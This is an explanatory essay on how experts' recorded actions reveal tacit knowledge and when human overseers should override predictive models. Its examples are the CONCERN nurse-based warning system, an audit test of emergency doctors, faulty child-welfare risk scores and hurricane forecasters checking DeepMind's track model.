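Experts usually act on their judgments even when they can't explain them. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient goes back to check on him, and a doctor admits someone whose test results look fine. Hospitals and public agencies record many of these actions as they happen, so researchers can look for tacit knowledge in the records without asking anyone for reasons. This avoids the main problem with written rubrics, which omit whatever experts can't put into words. But workload, fears and rules also affect what people do, and their effects are hard to separate from those of expert knowledge.

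### Worry in a nurse's records

Nurses on hospital wards measure heart rate, breathing and other vital signs on a regular schedule. When they notice something troubling, such as paler skin or slight confusion, they tend to check the patient more often and write more down. Doctors rarely read the extra entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), an early warning system that uses these entries.

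CONCERN counts what nurses have recorded over the past 12 hours but does not use the measured values, so it treats a heart rate of 70 the same as one of 140. It treats checks at unusual hours separately from routine ones. It also counts nurses' comments, the scheduled medicines they withheld and the extra medicines they gave, and it searches their notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain or general concern. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red score. The developers set the thresholds so that 2 to 3 per cent of patients would be red and 20 to 25 per cent yellow, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021).

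Comments about blood oxygen show why the number of entries can be more informative than the values. A nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold his blood oxygen steady. The reading then stays normal while he gets worse, and nurses often add a comment to alert the doctor. CONCERN counts these comments, so it can detect a decline that a system using only the readings would miss.

Hospitals had already tried asking nurses to record their worry directly, for example with a Dutch checklist of worry indicators. Recording worry this way adds to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN needs no new entries. Its red score is an alarm in the sense used earlier and does not identify the illness.

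When Rossetti and colleagues tested the model on past records, patients with a red score had about 13 times the risk of patients with a green one. The risk covered death, cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an emergency team call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A red score predicted an event 48 hours later about as well as a high score on either of two standard systems based on vital signs predicted one 6 hours later. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes this as detecting decline nearly two days earlier. That description is loose because the researchers compared how well the scores predicted events, not when each system first flagged the same patient.

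Some of these events are decisions by staff. A worried nurse may both check a patient more often and call the emergency team, so her records would predict the call even if the patient was never in danger. Deaths are a better test, and were one of the two main outcomes in the trial that followed.

### The trial on 74 hospital units

Sarah Rossetti and her colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units in two US health systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units because nurses and doctors move between patients, and a doctor who saw the scores for some patients might treat the others differently. Staff on some units saw the coloured score in their patient list, while staff on the others gave usual care without it. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025)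 reports 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 without.

| Outcome | With CONCERN, compared with usual care |
| --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% |
| Length of stay | About 4% shorter |
| Sepsis | About 7% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | About 25% higher risk |

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of death at any given time was 36 per cent lower with CONCERN. Peter Liu gives the range as 22 to 47 per cent. Before adjustment, there was one fewer death for every 250 patients, or about 130 fewer deaths on the CONCERN units than if their patients had died at the usual-care rate.

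The paper first reported a larger effect on length of stay, which many summaries still repeat. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a correction that changed the ratio of the two groups' stays from 0.91 to 0.96. At the corrected ratio, an average stay of six days would be about six hours shorter.

David Albers, one of CONCERN's developers, said in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) that 12 per cent more people left the hospital alive. Survival was 99.45 per cent with CONCERN and 99.05 per cent with usual care, so he cannot have meant that 12 per cent more patients survived. He may have meant how quickly patients went home alive.

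The extra transfers to intensive care may have come in time to save patients, or they may have included some who would have recovered on the ward. Since deaths fell, at least some of the extra transfers were probably useful. But a hospital with few intensive-care beds might not be able to respond to the scores in the same way.

A reduction in deaths in a randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a model's accuracy on old records. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with another warning score displayed in the same way. Training the staff and putting a colour beside each name may have helped regardless of what the score measured. The hospitals belonged to two large health systems on the US East Coast, and the trial excluded transplant and cancer units. Such a large effect is also unusual for a warning system. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 trials of hospital surveillance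 and found no clear reduction in deaths from any of the three main types of system, though most of the estimates were very uncertain. They did not pool CONCERN with the others, partly because its trial included intensive-care units. Another trial in different hospitals would show whether the effect can be repeated.

### Workload, bias and consent

Nurses' records reflect workload and experience as well as worry about the patient. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who did not work on the trial, points out that record-keeping varies between units and between nurses on the same unit. On a busy shift, nurses may take measurements on time but enter them hours later. A short-staffed ward may also make fewer optional checks, so a patient could stay green because nurses had no time for extra checks. Software can detect late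 entries but can't recover checks that nobody made. Rossetti and colleagues add that an expert's actions can't always be distinguished from a beginner's. For example, a new nurse may check often because she is unsure of herself.

Some patients also get more checks than others who are equally ill. *Moving beyond the empty cell* describes an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients. After adjustment for how ill they were, Black patients had their blood sugar measured 6 per cent more often than White patients, and Hispanic patients 11 per cent more often. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* found that patients aged 65 and over had about 12 temperature checks in their first day, while those aged 18 to 30 had about 10. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, however, found few differences in how often sepsis patients had a blood test for lactate, although women had fewer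 repeat tests.

If staff check one group more often for no medical reason, a model that counts checks will raise more false alarms for that group and miss more emergencies in others. CONCERN's developers adjusted its scores for demographic disparities. Such an adjustment makes the scores fairer if it removes a difference caused by prejudice. But if nurses check older patients more often because they have seen such patients decline faster, the adjustment discards something the nurses know.

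The scores can also change the behaviour they measure. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that including vital-sign checks in a model may create feedback loops. Suppose a nurse normally checks a patient every four hours but starts checking every two hours because she is worried. His score turns yellow, and a ward rule requires nurses to check yellow patients every two hours. She then has to keep checking that often even after she has stopped worrying, so the score may stay yellow. The prediction confirms itself, as it did with the physician who spread typhoid, except that here it affects only the patient's records and doesn't make him sicker.

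Nurses may also start making extra entries to get a doctor's attention. Gleason thinks this could be good because it gives nurses a more effective way to show their worry. But the entries are informative partly because nurses make them for another purpose. If only some nurses learn to raise a score, the scores will partly reflect which nurses know the system. Hospitals can't prevent this by keeping the method secret, since staff can click on a score to see what raised it. They could check whether red scores still predict trouble as well as before. This would preferably be done on wards where staff don't see the scores, because a correct warning can look wrong if it leads to successful treatment.

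Using nurses' records this way raises a question of consent. The trial had ethics approval and enrolled every adult on the study units except hospice and palliative-care patients. Interviews with nurses and doctors were voluntary, but the model used the routine records of every nurse who worked on those units. Using these records to warn of a patient's decline is close to the reason nurses keep them, but using them to judge the nurses would be different. If a manager asked why one nurse's patients were so often yellow, the nurse might respond by checking them less. Before going live, a hospital should therefore tell nurses what the system counts and rule out using it for performance reviews.

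### A test of what emergency doctors know

CONCERN's developers built their model on the assumption that nurses know something the vital signs do not yet show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this kind of assumption and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for these patients. It combines nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out some things a doctor can learn by talking to patients, such as whether they take blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

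The researchers had records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within 30 days.

| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing hospital who were admitted |
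| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The rules made more correct decisions than the doctors, but this partly reflects the doctors' caution. Of 1,000 such patients, about 420 would need hospital care. The doctors would admit 860 and send home about 4 who needed it. A rule of admitting everyone above 1 would admit 800 but send home about 8 who needed it, so a hospital might reasonably prefer either approach.

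These figures do not show whether the doctors know anything the score leaves out. A doctor can make more mistakes than a formula and still have information that would improve it. Alur and colleagues therefore test a null hypothesis, which is the claim that the doctors have no such information. Let *X* be the nine inputs, *D* the doctor's decision and *Y* whether the patient turned out to need hospital. The null hypothesis is that

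P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *X*).

This means that once you know the inputs, knowing the doctor's decision does not help you predict any better what will happen to the patient. The test has four steps.

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes among these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions, so that each gets the decision the doctor made for the other. Count the mistakes again.
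4. Repeat the third step many times. Work out how often the shuffled decisions contain fewer mistakes than the real ones, counting ties as half.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the inputs, it should not matter which patient in a pair got which decision, so the real decisions should do no better than typical shuffled ones. If shuffling nearly always adds mistakes, the doctors were telling apart patients whose inputs look the same.

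Suppose two patients have identical inputs. The doctor admits the first, who needs an urgent procedure, and sends the second home, where he recovers. Both decisions are right, and swapping them would make both wrong. If both patients had recovered without treatment, swapping the decisions would still leave one needless admission. If the doctor had admitted both, swapping would change nothing. The test therefore depends only on pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ.

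Now suppose there are six such pairs, and the doctor was right in five. Tossing a coin for each pair would get all six right 1 time in 64, and exactly five right 6 times in 64. Counting the second result as half, because it ties with the doctor's score, gives 1/64 + 3/64, or about 6 per cent. That is suggestive, but luck could explain it. Alur and colleagues found this split among their first 100 pairs, and their 1,000 random shuffles gave 6.1 per cent.

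In the test with 1,000 pairs, the two patients in each pair were identical on the nine inputs. Swapping would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. The chance of getting a split at least that lopsided from coin tosses is less than one in ten billion. No algorithm that uses only those nine inputs could have told the patients in a pair apart.

### What 42 out of 44 means

The test counts only pairs in which the two patients had different outcomes, so this result doesn't show that doctors are right 95 per cent of the time when they disagree with the score. Suppose that in 500 pairs the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home. In 42 pairs only the admitted patient needed hospital, in 2 only the other one did, and in 456 neither did. The test would give the same result, and the doctors would have real knowledge, yet 458 of the 500 admissions would have been unnecessary.

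So the test can show that a hospital would lose information by automating the decision, but not which overrides to accept. To learn that, the hospital has to track what happens to patients after an override. It could count how many needed treatment among those the doctor admitted against the score's recommendation, and among those the doctor sent home against it. Doctors might be good at one kind of override and poor at the other, which would fit Kahneman and Klein's warning that expertise is usually fractionated.

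The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. In the study, roughly half of the admitted patients had an outcome that justified admission, compared with about 3 per cent of those sent home. Some of that gap must reflect good judgment. But a specialist may have treated bleeding in an admitted patient that would have stopped at home without treatment, and this would have counted as a correct prediction by the emergency doctor. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting patients who came back, and it also helped that a different doctor usually decided on the procedure. They acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that change outcomes. A hospital could avoid this problem by asking emergency doctors to predict which patients will need a procedure, among those it will admit anyway.

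The result also applies only to those nine inputs. If the hospital added blood thinner use and the doctor's notes to the model's inputs, the doctors' advantage might shrink or disappear, and someone would have to run the test again. With hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients would be similar enough to pair. Alur and colleagues suggest training one model with the doctors' decisions and another without them, then comparing the two on new patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops the idea into a way of combining doctors' judgments with an algorithm, using the judgments to separate patients whom the algorithm cannot distinguish.

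### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a risk tool let researchers study overrides directly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. One part of the score was the estimated risk that the child would be placed outside the home. If that part reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

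The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the tool had displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Most scoring errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a case was mandatory.

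| Cases | Share the screeners sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| All cases displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

The screeners clearly relied on more than the displayed score. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they chose to investigate about as many when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. Social workers who visited the families mostly supported these choices. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the social workers offered services in more than half of the cases investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range. But a social worker's decision is still another person's opinion, like the radiologists' labels, and nobody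 visited the families the screeners had turned down.

The screeners may not have noticed that the tool was wrong. Even if they had ignored it, their decisions would have matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, because they would have relied on the call and the family's real history. But they did pay some attention to it. In cases that should have been mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent afterwards. They probably treated the score as one piece of evidence among several and gave more weight to what they could see for themselves.

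The screeners could also have put much of what they saw into words. They still had the county's records, including the correct information on past cases that the tool was misreading. A screener who found three earlier investigations in a file could have said exactly why a low score was wrong. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether those who start work after such a tool is in place will do as well.

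The screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the score, and a screener probably fears missing a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit. But an investigation is a serious burden on a family, so a county should not assume that overrides protect equally well against both kinds of error.

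The overrides also do not seem to have revealed the fault. Screeners sent about 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation, and each decision could have looked like an ordinary difference of opinion. A county could look for such faults by tracking how often staff override the tool at each score. For example, if the share of lowest-scoring cases sent for investigation suddenly rose from, say, its usual 15 per cent to 30, the county should check the tool's inputs, even if no screener could say what was wrong.

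Another approach is to use the screeners' decisions to improve the model. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes learning from cases that experts decide consistently, and tests this on child-welfare hotline data. But screeners who share a prejudice about a neighbourhood will also be consistent, and a model trained on their decisions would repeat that prejudice. Before adopting such a model, the county should check whether children whose cases it would turn down later come to harm, using records that do not depend on a screener's decision, such as hospital visits.

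## Hurricane forecasters: checking a model with a better record than its overseers

The child-welfare screeners were right not to follow a tool that was showing them wrong scores. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) have a harder decision, because they oversee an AI model that now predicts where storms will go more accurately than they do. They find out within days which forecast was right, so the accuracy of both the forecasters and the model is unusually well documented.

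### How the NHC makes and scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds for eight times up to five days ahead. Forecasters start from several kinds of model. Physics models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, and statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus models combine the forecasts of other models. Some take a simple average, while others, such as the NHC's HCCA, give more weight to models with good records and correct their known biases.

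Some models finish too late to use directly. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast based on conditions at noon and due at 3 p.m. The main American physics model's noon run is not ready until about 4 p.m., so the NHC takes the 6 a.m. run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon. A forecaster then decides which models best suit the storm and how to blend them. Dan Brown, who runs the NHC's operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can "wildly flip" between runs.

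Google DeepMind's model uses much less information. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), it takes a snapshot of the atmosphere from a European forecasting system and applies patterns it learned from weather data going back to 1940 and from records of past storms. The NHC began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its consensus models in 2026.

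After each season, National Hurricane Center (NHC) staff review all the data and settle on a "best track" for every storm, using judgment to smooth it. The NHC's *Forecast Verification* defines track error as the distance between the forecast position and the best track, and strength error as the difference in wind speed, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The forecasters' employer therefore produces the record used to score their forecasts. But smoothing typically moves a position by only 5 to 10 miles, which matters little for forecasts made several days ahead.

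### The model's record

The table gives average errors for 2025 from Cangialosi and colleagues, who scored the official and DeepMind forecasts on the same cases. Each cell shows the official error first and DeepMind's second. Track errors are in nautical miles and strength errors in knots.

| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic strength | Eastern Pacific strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
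| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's track error was 18 per cent lower than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic, and 22 per cent lower at five days in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters' tracks were slightly better at five days in the Atlantic, but that comparison covers only 59 forecasts. In predicting storm strength, the forecasters roughly matched the model in the Atlantic and beat it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

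Forecasters could often see the model's output before issuing their own forecasts, so copying its track would have made them more accurate on average. Early in 2025, when the model was new, they could not have known this.

The model's lead over the official track forecast grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports that through September 6 the model beat the official track forecast by up to 30 per cent at five days. It also reports that the model did about as well as the official forecast on strength, where HCCA did best. The figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) says the model was still ahead on track in mid-October.

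Most of the 2026 evidence is from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes. The NHC published its 2025 scores at the end of March 2026, so the final scores for 2026 will probably come out in spring 2027.

Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The gain depends on which forecast the model is compared with. In the Atlantic in 2025, its three-day track error was close to the European physics model's two-day error of 65.2 nautical miles, but HCCA's two-day error was only 52.5. The model gained about nine hours of lead time over the official forecast.

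### What forecasters still add

The forecasters' best measured advantage is in predicting a storm's strength. Rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is especially dangerous because people have little time to prepare. From 2023 to 2025 the NHC detected more of these episodes than the models it was compared with. DeepMind's model does not appear by name in the comparison, and it had been running for only one of the three seasons. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's was the best model at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, but performed poorly at shorter range.

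Forecasters also know the models' biases. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill on strength, largely because it was trained on coarse data in which hurricanes look too weak. A forecaster who knows this can use its track and ignore its winds. In August 2026 the model's developers added a correction that cut the strength error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. Software can usually take over corrections that are the same every time, leaving forecasters the judgments that differ from storm to storm.

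DeepMind's model can match or beat human forecasters even on unusual storms. Hurricane Melissa in 2025 was very hard to predict because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed widely. Four days before it hit Jamaica, the official track was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, and DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better. When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf coast in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana, so a forecaster who trusted the majority would have been wrong. DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the NHC's blended forecast was better on Isaias's strength.

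Brown argues that specialists matter more than ever because, unlike an algorithm, they examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much this analysis improves the forecast. The NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues credit the extra aircraft data. But the same data also improve the models, so the result does not show how much the forecasters' own analysis contributes.

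Steadiness is easier to measure. From 2023 to 2025 the official forecast changed less from one issue to the next than the main physics and consensus models did, though that comparison left out DeepMind's model. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller track errors than the official ones but shifted much more from run to run, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. Judging forecasters by track error alone therefore counts a deliberate choice against them. But averaging the last few runs of DeepMind's model might make it steadier too, and the NHC should compare its forecasters with that average before crediting the benefit to human judgment.

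The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, says forecasters also translate a forecast into the hazards people will face. A storm that passes 20 miles from its predicted path has a small track error, but it may flood a different town. Part of this skill is measured, since the NHC's forecasts of how far strong winds extend beat its consensus model for wind extent. The value of the NHC's advice is mostly asserted. Measuring it would require finding out whether people who received the advice made better decisions than they would have from the model's output alone.

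### The case for deferring

The argument for trusting a formula over an expert goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that formulas nearly always did as well as clinicians or better. Kahneman and Klein cite 136 later comparisons with similar results. Much of a formula's advantage comes from its consistency, so an expert who overrides it whenever she likes may lose that advantage.

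Meehl also described the standard exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is too rare an event for the formula to include, is easy to verify, and almost settles the question.

The danger is that people find too many exceptions like the broken leg. Suppose that over 100 evenings the professor breaks his leg once. An observer spots it, but she also imagines a good reason to override the formula on ten other evenings. The professor stays at home on the evening of the broken leg and, by chance, on one of the other ten. The observer is right in 2 of her 11 overrides, and the formula would have been right in the other 9.

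A hurricane forecaster might have reason to override a model if an aircraft reports that the storm's centre has re-formed some distance away since the model's input data were collected. She has to know what data the model received, and when. If the data already included the report, overriding the model because of it counts the same evidence twice.

### When to override

Suppose a model and a forecaster each make 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether hurricane-force winds will reach a certain town. The model is right 900 times and the forecaster 850 times, and they disagree on 150. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the model's lead of 50 comes entirely from the disagreements. The model must therefore be right in 100 of these and the forecaster in 50. If she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, she should always defer to the model.

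But suppose she noted, before each outcome was known, whether she had fresh aircraft data that the model lacked.

| Kind of disagreement | Cases | Forecaster right | Model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She had data the model lacked | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| She did not | 120 | 26 | 94 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 100 |

If she overrides the model only when she has the extra data, the final forecast is right 918 times, more often than either would be alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, the most demanding of the three ways they say oversight can work. The other two are taking over when the system fails and catching its errors.

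Let *h* be the chance that the forecaster is right, given that she disagrees with the model in this kind of case, and *m* the chance that the model is right in the same cases. She should override when

*h* > *m*.

On a yes-or-no question one of them must be right, so *h* has to be above 50 per cent to justify overriding the model. When there are more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, and 40 per cent may be enough if the model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The common mistake is to compare *h* with the model's overall accuracy. In the example, when the forecaster has fresh data and disagrees with the model, she has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the model has only 20 per cent, but she would wrongly defer if she compared her 80 per cent with the model's overall 90 per cent.

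The rule doesn't require her to explain herself. She could mark some disagreements as strong hunches, and if those were right more often than the model, the NHC would have good reason to act on them. It would need enough cases to rule out luck, though, since coin flips would get at least four overrides out of five right 19 per cent of the time. She also has to choose the categories of disagreement in advance, or she can always find one in which her past overrides look good.

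The rule is about what to believe. As with the whale quota, the right action also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so officials may be right to warn a town even if dangerous winds will probably miss it according to both the model and the forecaster.

A forecaster can improve a more accurate model's prediction of a storm's track by blending it with her own. If her errors and the model's were independent and neither was biased, the best blend would weight each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error. With typical errors of 60 miles for the model and 90 for her, her forecast would get about 31 per cent of the weight, and the blend's typical error would be about 50 miles. The gain is smaller if she has already seen the model's track, because her errors will then resemble the model's.

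### Losing the skill to oversee

NHC forecasters can keep making good overrides only if they stay good at forecasting. The best-known warning that using AI may erode such skill comes from the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI tool, and compared colonoscopies done without the tool on 795 patients in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

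The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths even if their skill hadn't changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would be easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for a year, then test them all without it on similar patients.

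Hurricane forecasters are better protected in one way, because they get prompt, clear feedback on every forecast. But if they keep moving their forecasts closer to DeepMind's, the official scores will improve while becoming a worse measure of what the forecasters could do alone. New forecasters may never learn to work without the model. For at least some storms, the NHC could have forecasters record their own track and strength forecasts before they see the AI output, and score those forecasts separately. This would give them practice and provide the records that the override rule needs.

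In the example above, the forecaster was right in 24 of the 30 disagreements in which she had extra data. If lack of practice reduced that to 14, the model would be right in the other 16, and she should defer to it even when she has extra data.
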